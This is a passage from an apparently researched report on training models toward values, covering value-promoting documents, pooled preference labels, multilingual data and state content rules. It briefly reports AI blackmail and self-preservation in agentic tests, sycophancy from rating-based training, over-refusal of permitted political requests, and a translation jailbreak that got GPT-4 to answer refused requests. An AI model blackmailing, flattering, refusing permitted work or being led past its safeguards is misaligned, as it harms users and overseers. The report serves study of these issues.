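| Kutasov and colleagues | Up to 350 million | General chats; in one experiment, also reinforcement learning about harm | Less blackmail; advantage lasted |
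| Tice and colleagues | 500 million to 5.5 billion | General chats and preferences | Large improvement on two-choice questions |
| Cho and colleagues | 137 or 258 million | General chats, then mathematics | Less blackmail; no lasting benefit under pressure |
| OpenAI | 340 million | Reasoning, mathematics and coding | Small effect on two-choice questions; none on agentic tests |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5 million | Unrelated instructions | Advantage over chats disappeared |

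The amount of later training doesn't explain the difference well. Tice and colleagues' late-added documents contained 500 million tokens and still had an effect after roughly 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning, eight times as many. The animal documents lost their advantage after only 5,000 examples, which even at 500 tokens each would contain half as many tokens as the animal documents did.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains this difference. They added documents to a chat-trained model, while Tice and colleagues added theirs to a base model. Order may well matter, and Google DeepMind's experience with checkpoints gives this some support. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues also used chat-trained models in their email experiment and got some of the largest improvements. Their later demonstrations, unlike the unrelated instructions,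 reinforced the values in the documents.

The behaviour that later training rewards therefore seems to matter more than the amount of training. Demonstrations of the same values give the model practice in acting on the documents, and harmlessness training gives it some. Mathematics and coding give it almost none, though they can still improve behaviour for other reasons. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's models, including the one trained without documents, improved on every chat test except blackmail, and this left less for the documents to add.

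The results also depend on the tests. Tice and colleagues' documents and questions are about the same kinds of choice, so a model could pick the safer of the listed options by remembering that AI systems in such stories do so. An agent halfway through a coding task has no such list to choose from. OpenAI's results weaken as the tests become less like the documents. Cho and colleagues' results also suggest that documents can change a model's default behaviour without teaching it to hold to that behaviour when someone argues against it.

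A cleaner experiment would start from one base model and vary only the documents, the later training and how much the test differs from the documents. It would also include documents promoting the opposite values, as OpenAI did, to separate the effect of the values promoted from the effect of raising the subject.

The developer with twenty principles has least reason to expect the fortyfold saving on comparisons between pairs of principles, where it would reduce the number needed from 760,000 to 19,000. Li and colleagues measured that saving on demonstrations about self-preservation, where the specification gave a clear answer. Cho and colleagues' documents at first improved the model's ability to resolve conflicts between values, but ordinary chat fine-tuning then erased the improvement.

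## Values that differ between groups and languages

The estimates so far assume that the developer has chosen one set of values, and that raters who disagree with it are making mistakes. But people also disagree because they hold different values, for instance about religion, authority or the roles of men and women. A developer who pools their labels can produce a model that suits one group and fails another, and may not be able to tell from the labels that this has happened.

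### What pooling does to a 60–40 split

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the chatbot prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" as an example of a request that divides people. Some would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters always choose the secular reply and 40 per cent always choose the religious one.

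A reward model trained on the pooled labels will score the secular reply higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. That is a weak preference, which nobody in this population has. Collecting a million more labels would only make the estimate more precise.

Reinforcement learning then turns the weak preference into a strong one. If the two replies start out equally likely and training subtracts 0.1 points of reward for each nat of divergence, the best policy multiplies the odds of the secular reply by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58, so the model gives that reply 98 per cent of the time. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) presents a general impossibility proof for training with a single reward model and describes the same outcome, in which the model follows the majority group's preferences and ignores the minority's.

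The developer can't tell from the labels that this has happened. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous choices between two responses reveal only the overall split, and that very different populations can produce the same split. The table applies the paper's formulas to three populations that all choose the secular reply 60 per cent of the time. Raters with no preference pick at random when they have to choose.

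| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Says "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, choosing secular 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose secular, 40% always religious | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose secular, 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

If everyone wavers between answers, the developer can average out the noise. If people fall into two firm camps, the developer can personalise the replies. If most people have no preference, the developer can have the model ask the user for more detail. The developer can tell the first two cases apart by asking the same raters twice, and can identify the third by giving raters a "no preference" button.

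The method can require many of these extra labels. To choose the right response to one question with 95 per cent confidence, the paper's guarantee requires 15,320 ordinary labels, 3,830 repeated pairs and 240 labels with the button, if the true figures are at least 0.2 from the cut-offs. The guarantee is very cautious. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used at most 704 labels per question, and the combination of all three kinds still identified the right response reliably. They did not test the method on real raters, who may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make a passing preference look like a firm one.

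### Why more pairs do not help

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that the developer can't identify the two groups if each rater labels only one pair of responses, even if the raters together cover many different pairs. In their example, a population split evenly between people with exactly opposite preferences produces a 50–50 result on every pair.

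The same algebra covers a 60–40 split. Suppose that the first group sees a reward gap of x between two responses and the second group sees a gap of −x. Under the Bradley-Terry model, where σ is the logistic function, the share of raters choosing the first response is

0.6σ(x) + 0.4σ(−x) = 0.4 + 0.2σ(x)

In a population where 20 per cent have the first group's preferences and 80 per cent are indifferent, the share is 0.2σ(x) + 0.8 × 0.5, the same as before. The two shares are equal for every possible pair, so a developer with one label from each of a billion raters could not tell whether 40 per cent of them hold the opposite value or nobody does.

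Offering a third response solves the problem. Suppose raters can also choose a reply that mixes religious and secular comfort, and each group scores its favourite reply 3, the mixed reply 0 and the other reply −3. With two opposed groups, about 5 per cent of raters choose the mixed reply. If 80 per cent of raters are indifferent, 28 per cent choose it. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that one choice among three options from each rater is generally enough to identify the mix of preferences. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the responses vary enough, and that what raters see doesn't depend on their type. It also assumes unlimited raters, so it doesn't show how many a developer needs.

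Letting users choose among three options instead of two brought a modest practical gain in an experiment that simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made a single choice. With two options, the trained models predicted the opposed users' preferences 52 and 55 per cent of the time. With three, both figures rose to 58 per cent. Models trained with the personalities known reached 76 and 77 per cent, so most of the possible improvement was not achieved.

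The longer rankings OpenAI collected for InstructGPT also meet the theorem's requirement of at least three options, but a developer loses this benefit by splitting the rankings into pairs without recording which pairs came from the same person.

### Knowing who gave each label

Recording an anonymous code for each rater takes almost no extra work and lets the developer look for groups of raters. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with EM-DPO. It starts with several copies of the model, one for each group, and uses each rater's choices to estimate how likely they are to belong to each group. It then trains each copy on all the labels, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

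Suppose 60 per cent of raters belong to group A and the rest to group B, and a rater makes a choice that 80 per cent of group A but only 40 per cent of group B would make. She is 75 per cent likely to belong to group A, and after three such choices she is 92 per cent likely to. Several labels from each person can therefore be more informative than the same number of labels each from a different person. Learning one person's preferences completely takes far more labels, because the number of varied comparisons has to grow with the number of parameters in the reward model.

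The team also tested EM-DPO on simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, who each answered 32 opinion-poll questions. EM-DPO had no data on the users' countries, yet it produced models about as accurate as those trained with that data. But a single model trained on everybody's answers was within 3 percentage points of EM-DPO for each country, so finding the groups helped only a little.

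Even a developer who wants a single model for everyone needs some information about raters. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a developer can't determine from anonymous comparisons which response has the highest average reward across groups. DPO instead favours the response that wins most often against the alternatives in the dataset, a rule known as the Borda count. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that, for any RLHF algorithm, there is a population whose average rewards differ from the algorithm's output by an arbitrarily large amount.

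The difference can favour a response that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size score summaries of different lengths.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, yet it wins 50.3 per cent of comparisons against either alternative, because two groups prefer it in each case. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives raters see. Using 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, the team found that changing how often each option appeared could alter the ranking on 306 questions and the winner on 136. Two developers could therefore ask the same people about the same responses but train their models to favour different ones.

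Two labels from each rater are enough to estimate how much preferences vary and to correct DPO approximately. The correction can be exact if every group labels every pair, but with more than three groups, any exact method that trains directly on preferences, as DPO does, has to discard all the pairs on which the groups disagree. If five groups chose independently at random, they would all agree on only one pair in sixteen. Training a reward model for each group and averaging the scores uses all the labels but takes more compute.

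### Datasets that record disagreement

Developers have begun to collect data that records who the raters are and preserves their differences. For PRISM (2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries compared responses from 21 models. But over 40 per cent of participants came from the United States and Britain, and over 65 per cent were white. Each prompt had only one annotator, so the data doesn't directly show how people differ over the same responses.

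Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues describe, fills some of these gaps. Its annotators chose among four responses and explained their choices in 44 per cent of cases. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. Meta paid the annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, well above the $20 assumed earlier for a crowd worker.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | PLURAL |
|---|---|---|---|
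| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 2,000 survey respondents |
| Countries | 75 | 5 | 20 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | about 500,000, model-made |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 | not reported |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% | none |

Before collecting the data, Meta's team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models, whose English responses matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. Nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression.

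This uniformity also limits what a model can learn from a preference dataset, because raters can't choose a religious reply if no model writes one. When the team drew four responses from a model in the usual way, a traditional response appeared in 15 per cent of sets on average. Asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent.

To measure the effect on training, the team used PRISM's prompts and had a model label the responses according to one value at a time. With PRISM's original responses, four common training methods barely moved models towards the chosen value. With the more varied responses, fine-tuned models beat the originals in around 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The same model labelled the responses and judged the comparisons, which may have inflated the results, but this was true for every dataset. Varying the responses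 is probably the cheapest improvement available to a developer whose raters disagree.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used models to turn existing survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into realistic requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The surveys cover 92 countries with nationally representative samples, so the same process could include many people whom labelling companies don't reach.

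The team fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B for five countries and compared the models' values with those in a separate study of national cultures. Training reduced the average error by between 16 per cent for Japan and 28 per cent for India. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the tuned model's responses more typical of their country than the original's about 66 per cent of the time, although the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant. The evaluators saw prompts on which the two models differed most, so the difference would be less noticeable in ordinary use.

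However, the five tuned models kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the five countries. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone kept 30 per cent, so DPO had lost some of the differences in the data. Training also made the models worse on one of the nine cultural dimensions, humane orientation. Liu and colleagues found that training on one value often changes a model's behaviour on others, and that the wording of the values barely predicts these changes. A developer who adapts a model to a country's views on authority therefore has to check the model's behaviour on other values too.

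### How the number of labels grows with the number of groups

If every group needs its own sample, the cost rises in proportion to the number of groups. The earlier estimate of 80,000 comparisons for twenty principles becomes 1.6 million for twenty groups, or $9 million at the Llama 2 price. Covering all 190 pairs of principles would take 15.2 million comparisons and cost $86 million.

Groups that share most of their preferences need fewer comparisons in total. According to Zhu and colleagues, the number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the reward model. If one group needs 80,000 comparisons, and all groups share nine-tenths of the weights but each has its own version of the remaining tenth, then G groups need 80,000 × (0.9 + 0.1G) comparisons.

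| Groups | Separate models | Nine-tenths shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 112,000 |
| 20 | 1.6 million | 232,000 |

The nine-tenths figure is an assumption, and it may be too optimistic for a developer interested in values. People in different groups probably agree about what makes an answer clear or accurate, so a model can learn this from everyone. They agree least about the principles that made separate groups necessary, so learning from everyone helps least with those principles.

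Researchers also need to recruit small groups deliberately, because a representative sample would need 4 million comparisons to include 80,000 from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. Countries are only one way to divide people. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation inside all five countries, so a model adapted to the average Indian could repeat the pooling problem within India.

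### Asking a public for one set of values

A developer can have the public agree on written principles instead of collecting labels from every group. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. That model showed less bias than a comparison model across nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

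The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on principles written by the public without making it less capable. It did not establish whether the participants would have recognised the model's behaviour as what they had voted for. Selecting statements for broad support also tends to leave out the issues that divide people most, and the model still has to respond when a user raises them.

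*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a permanent US body of 100 randomly selected citizens, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures. Companies would have to train a model on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts, but could use other constitutions for other customers. A government centre would check the submissions and evaluate models trained on them.

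Nobody has tried this, but we can estimate how well 100 people would represent a country. If 60 per cent of the public favours one side of an issue, a random panel of 100 would have a majority for the other side only about 2 per cent of the time. However, a group that makes up 2 per cent of the public has a 13 per cent chance of having no member on the panel. Panel members are also supposed to deliberate, so a minority member with a good argument may persuade others, which can't happen when a developer averages labels.

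A person or a model would still have to interpret the panel's choices in each case, as with any written principles. The panel could make this easier by also ruling on a few hundred specific conflicts, and the developer could use those rulings for training and testing.

### Languages

Much less preference data exists for most languages than for English. Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless data is entirely in English, and PRISM has only about 270 comparisons in other languages. Community Alignment has about 154,000 comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, an average of 38,500 per language. That is less than half the 80,000 estimated for twenty principles. These four languages each have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers, and a developer working in a language with little written text online will find far less data. General preference data like this also includes few examples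 of how to refuse dangerous requests.

A model's behaviour can differ between languages even when nobody intended it to. In Meta's survey, models leaned towards secular and self-expressive values in English and, less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some of them shifted towards traditional values and an emphasis on security, so testing a model's values in English doesn't establish what they are in another language. The text a model learned from in each language may explain these differences.

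Safety training can also fail to carry over from one language to another. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and got GPT-4 to answer ones it had refused in English. Current models may resist this better, but the result shows why developers need to test safety in every language they support. About 385 labelled cases per language, the same number as for model judges, would be enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate.

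A model can also learn a language without learning its speakers' values. Companies and governments have built regional models such as Nanda for Hindi and Jais for Arabic. According to Agarwal and colleagues, earlier research found that regional models are often fluent in the local language but still reflect American values. Training a model on more Hindi text will not necessarily teach it the values of Hindi speakers.

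Translating existing comparisons is one way to get more data. Assuming a comparison contains 400 words and a professional translator charges 10 cents a word, each translation costs $40, about seven times the Llama 2 price for a new label. Machine translation costs almost nothing, but it tends to be least reliable in the languages with the least data. In either case, the labels reflect the preferences of the original raters. A translated dataset can teach a model to refuse a dangerous request in Swahili, but not what Swahili speakers want from a condolence message.

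Model-made data in English has the opposite weakness. PLURAL, which is entirely in English, draws on the values of people in India and Japan but gives the model no practice in expressing them in Hindi or Japanese. For twenty principles, a developer could combine the two approaches by taking the values from survey answers, having a model write examples in the local language, and asking a few hundred native speakers to check the examples.

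### Many value sets or one

The argument for representing many value sets starts from the 41 per cent figure. If models match the preferences of fewer than half of people, the rest get an assistant that reflects someone else's outlook. This can also affect how people write. Agarwal and colleagues cite research in which AI writing suggestions pushed people towards Western styles. Choosing a single set of values by majority vote would leave minorities with the same problem, and using a citizens' panel might too.

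But adapting a model to a group can mean stereotyping its members. A user in Brazil may not share the average Brazilian's views, and often the model won't know which group a user belongs to. Some widely held values also conflict with the safety principles that developers apply everywhere. PLURAL includes training examples that defend survey respondents' views that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to jobs than women. Agarwal and colleagues chose not to filter out these examples and left it to others to decide how to use them.

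One argument for a single public set of values is that everyone can read it, argue about it and check whether the model follows it. Shirali and colleagues note that one policy for everyone may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. They also treat how to combine people's preferences as a social and political question. They favour the average, while the approach in *MaxMin-RLHF* protects whichever group does worst, and collecting more labels cannot determine which approach to choose.

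I think the single set is the better default, as long as it leaves plenty to the user. Many disagreements like the one about condolences don't need group data at all, because the user can say that she is religious, or the model can ask. A single set also takes much less data. If fifteen of the twenty principles were common to everyone and only five varied between twenty groups, the developer would need 460,000 comparisons instead of 1.6 million. If users could set those five themselves, the developer would need examples of the model following such settings, but wouldn't have to guess anyone's values from their country.

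User choice works less well when the answer affects someone else. An employer who asks for help writing a hiring policy may believe men have a stronger claim to jobs, and may come from a country where most people agree. The women who apply had no say in how the employer set up the assistant, so the common principles have to cover that case.

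## How content regulation shapes training data and feedback

Governments prescribe some of the values a model is aligned to. They can influence training by restricting the data a developer may collect, prescribing what a model may produce, or requiring tests and reports. China does all three in great detail. The European Union mostly restricts data and requires disclosure, with a few outright bans, while the United States government sets conditions on the models it buys.

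### China's Interim Measures

China's main rules on generative AI, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English translation from Digital Policy Alert), took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that trains a model only for research or internal use doesn't have to follow them.

Article 4 requires generated content to "adhere to core socialist values", twelve terms that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012, including prosperity, democracy, harmony, justice and patriotism. These terms give a developer very little to train on. The list of prohibited content that follows is more useful, covering content that subverts state power, damages the national image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. The same article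 prohibits discrimination and protects privacy, reputation and intellectual property.

Developers must get their training data from legitimate sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. If they use labellers, they have to write clear and specific labelling rules, train the labellers and check samples of their work.

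A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, for instance by training the model further, and report it to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. Officials can ask any provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there is and what rules the labellers followed.

### The standard now in force

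The Interim Measures don't state how clean a dataset must be or how often a model may fail. A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, sets those limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard. It is officially a recommended standard, although its purpose is to support registration and testing. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

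The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and the use of their likeness. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Only three of the 31 are mainly about protecting the state: inciting subversion, endangering national security or the national image, and encouraging separatism.

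| Stage | Minimum amount | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source | A random sample before and after collection | Drop the source if over 5% is unlawful or "unhealthy" |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | None |
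| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000, updated monthly | 90% of answers acceptable, from a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | At least 95% refused, from a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, updated monthly | At most 5% refused, from a sample of 300 |

These thresholds allow a lot of prohibited material in the training data. A dataset of 23.8 trillion tokens, like Beam's, could contain 476 billion tokens of unlawful or unhealthy text and still meet the 98 per cent threshold, if those items were of average length. Filtering to this standard therefore won't stop a model from learning about forbidden subjects, so the developer has to control its output on them by other means.

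Labellers must pass an assessment that covers the relevant laws. For data meant to make the model safer, a second person has to approve every label, which adds considerably to the cost. For data that teaches ordinary skills, the developer only has to check a sample of each batch. If the sample contains mistakes, the labellers redo the batch, and if it contains unlawful content, the developer discards the whole batch.

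The two sets of refusal questions limit both how little and how much a model can refuse. The questions it should answer must cover 13 topics, including China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, so a model that refuses everything political should fail. However, the developer writes the questions, and each topic needs only 20 of the 500. A model that refused all 20 questions on one topic would have a refusal rate of 4 per cent and would usually pass.

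### One model's route to release

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a chatbot on a large web forum. It samples 1,000 posts and finds unlawful or unhealthy content in 60 of them. That is 6 per cent, so the company has to drop the whole forum, including the acceptable posts. At 4 per cent, it could have kept the forum and filtered out the bad posts. The standard counts a domain, a supplier or an open dataset as a source, so a company may be able to keep part of a mixed dataset by assessing each website in it separately.

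The company can also use foreign text, which for this purpose includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. It must combine this "reasonably" with domestic text, but the standard sets no ratio.

The next step is fine-tuning, where the model should learn to refuse requests for help inciting people to overthrow the government. A few hundred examples may be enough to teach that. But refusing to explain how the National People's Congress works counts against the model, so somebody has to write or approve an acceptable answer. At the earlier rate of 4,000 comparisons per principle, the 31 risks would take 124,000 comparisons. These would cost about $700,000 at the Llama 2 price, not including the second reviewer's pay, and a large company can easily afford that.

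The company then adds a filter outside the model. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes two layers of control in Chinese chatbots, alignment training and keyword filtering. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, a 2025 audit, gives an example of the second. Researchers sent 646 politically sensitive topics to DeepSeek-R1 through its API, and in some cases received only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A keyword list needs no training examples, and the company can update it within hours of a news event. But it is crude, and a filter on a sensitive date may also block a question about train times that day.

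Once the chatbot passes the company's own tests, the regulator tests it. Companies prepare far more questions than the standard's minimum. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024, as quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, that the Cyberspace Administration of China wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions from each company, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the questions to decline concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The three risks about protecting the state make up a tenth of the standard's list, but politics evidently takes up a much larger share of the work.

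Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who told the Financial Times that a team of officials came to the office to run the audit. The company failed and didn't know exactly why, so it asked other companies, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This is very poor feedback for training, because a developer who knows only that the model failed can't tell which examples to add. The safest response is to make the model more cautious about everything political.

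In *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, Woo reports for the Wall Street Journal that developers can now hire specialised agencies to help them pass. An agency that has seen many companies pass and fail has information that no single developer could collect alone.

Regulation continues after a model is released. The 2024 reporting described a rule that chatbots must cut off users who ask improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that the authorities also took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in three months. Each removal gives the developer another example of what officials won't accept, but not an acceptable alternative.

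### Rules for human-like services

Since 15 July 2026, China has had separate rules for AI companions and other services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules don't cover customer service, work assistants, education or research. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article.

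These rules apply core socialist values to training data as well as outputs. Developers must also clean and label the data in line with Chinese law, make it more diverse, inspect it routinely, and assess the safety of any synthetic data. The law firm mentions negative sampling, which generally means training with examples of what the model should avoid, as one way to make content safer.

China now prohibits providers from letting their services cater excessively to users, encourage emotional dependence or damage users' real relationships. This limits how developers can use feedback. A person who depends on an AI companion will probably rate it highly and talk to it for hours, so a model trained on ratings or time spent would learn to do what the law prohibits. Training on user ratings also contributed to OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update.

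The rules also require separate consent, or another basis in law, before a provider can train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations. Real conversations with people in distress are probably the best guide to what such people say and which replies help them, but they contain a lot of sensitive information, such as details of a user's health. A developer who can't get consent must rely more on invented conversations.

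Providers must assess safety before launch, and again when they reach 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The maximum fine is only about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service. Three major platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, announced shortly before the rules took effect that they were suspending their AI agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), and those features produce no new feedback while they are suspended.

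### The predicted shortage

In 2023, it was reasonable to predict that these demands would leave Chinese developers short of usable data and feedback. The country's internet was already heavily censored, and developers would have to discard more of what was left, pay trained labellers and anticipate what officials would accept. In 2024, the Language Log post about the Hangzhou company went further, predicting that the testing would make China's AI efforts "end in abject failure".

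That has not happened. In September 2026, Xiaomi reported that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. SiliconANGLE published the figure in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026), along with scores of 45 and 44 for two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The leading American model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, according to Artificial Analysis. American limits on exporting advanced chips to China are at least as plausible a cause of the remaining gap as censorship.

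Chinese researchers and officials report a shortage of data. Lin (2025), in *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation of AI*, describes China's training data as too scarce, low in quality and scattered, and blames commercial conditions, regulation and poor use of government data. Lin proposes being lenient about what goes into a model and strict about what comes out. A draft government plan from April 2026, which CSET translated as *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets*, treats data as a growing bottleneck, especially for robots and other systems that act in the physical world, though a shortage of data for robots has very little to do with core socialist values.

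The rules are also less demanding than they looked in 2023. They exempt research and allow foreign data and some unlawful text. Models can now produce most of the fine-tuning data, and developers can handle many forbidden subjects by blocking them. The prediction wrongly assumed that a restriction on some topics would apply to all data, but proofs and code don't need political approval.

For the same reason, high scores in coding and mathematics don't show that developers have enough good feedback on history or politics. On those subjects, regulation makes the answers themselves worse. Semafor reports that some officials also worry that too much regulation would leave China in the "second tier", so the authorities evidently see some trade-off between control and progress.

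### Refusals and political answers

Overall refusal rates understate how much Chinese models censor sensitive topics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, which tracked several models from July to September 2025, found that DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent of requests in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese. Its refusals were concentrated on sensitive Chinese topics, and the totals are low because most of the requests were about other things. In English, DeepSeek was more likely to refuse questions about free speech and liberalism in China, and in Chinese, questions about the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule.

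Refusals are only part of the censorship. According to *Refusal Steering* (2025), leading Chinese models often respond to sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or giving the government's account. A count of refusals would record all of these as answers. The standard also encourages these responses, because its limit on refusals gives developers a reason to replace refusals with approved answers.

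SpeechMap.ai asked several Chinese models 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects in English, Chinese and Finnish. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* reports that the answers were more biased towards the state in Chinese than in the other languages.

*Controlling information in the age of AI*, by Reporters Without Borders, reports that three major Chinese chatbots provided no information when asked about Liu Xiaobo, the writer and human rights defender who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. The test covered only three chatbots and one subject, but the omission is unlikely to be accidental given that he is a Nobel laureate.

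### Adding and removing a stance

A developer may need very little data to make a model take a prescribed position. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen little or no Chinese state media, was trained further on news scripted by the Chinese state. After 6,400 examples, the model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the training had no effect, according to Osmonbekov's Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026). The article also reports that after 64,000 examples the model described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy.

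At 800 tokens each, the 6,400 examples would total about 5 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion, roughly 400,000 times as many. A model that knew little about the subject was probably easier to influence than one trained on plenty of text from both sides. The added text also came last, so no later training diluted its effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animals contained a similar number of tokens, and they lost their advantage after unrelated fine-tuning.

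State media can influence models without anyone intending it. Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Across 37 countries, models tended to describe those with less press freedom more favourably in the country's main language than in English. This comparison can't rule out other differences between languages, but the retraining experiment shows that state media in the training data could cause the effect.

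The team audited these models in 2023 and 2024. Messing, a team member, later tested newer models and found that they completed distinctive phrases from state media much more often. Newer models may memorise more text of every kind, so this doesn't establish that they have become more favourable to Beijing.

Removing a prescribed stance also seems to take a modest amount of data. In *Open-sourcing R1 1776* (2025), the search company Perplexity describes retraining DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it had avoided, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics, or roughly 130 per topic. *Refusal Steering* describes getting balanced answers from a Qwen model by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. In such cases the model had kept the relevant knowledge, and its training had mostly changed what it would say.

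### Neutrality as a condition of sale in the United States

US President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. Under the order, these models should be truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it is meant to exclude.

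The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A developer must supply at least its acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model card, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that breach the two principles. An agency can also ask how the developer trained and tested the model and what controls apply to its answers. The order discourages agencies from demanding the model's parameters. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer didn't comply, the developer may have to pay for removing the model.

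The guidance doesn't specify a number of test questions or a pass mark. A developer can therefore meet much of the burden with documents it already has, such as a published specification. It will probably also want evidence from paired requests. For example, it could ask for the best case for a policy and the best case against it, then compare the quality of the two answers. Anthropic reports a score of 94 per cent for political even-handedness on its own evaluation, according to Osmonbekov.

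A model that scores well for fairness on American partisan questions may be less fair on other political subjects. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body, tested ten commercial models from American companies and DeepSeek. The models refused 34 per cent of requests for criticism of governments in five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 per cent for five freer countries. The testers were in Australia, where those restrictions don't apply. Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five protest flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles III, but none of the five about Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, so such refusals are avoidable.

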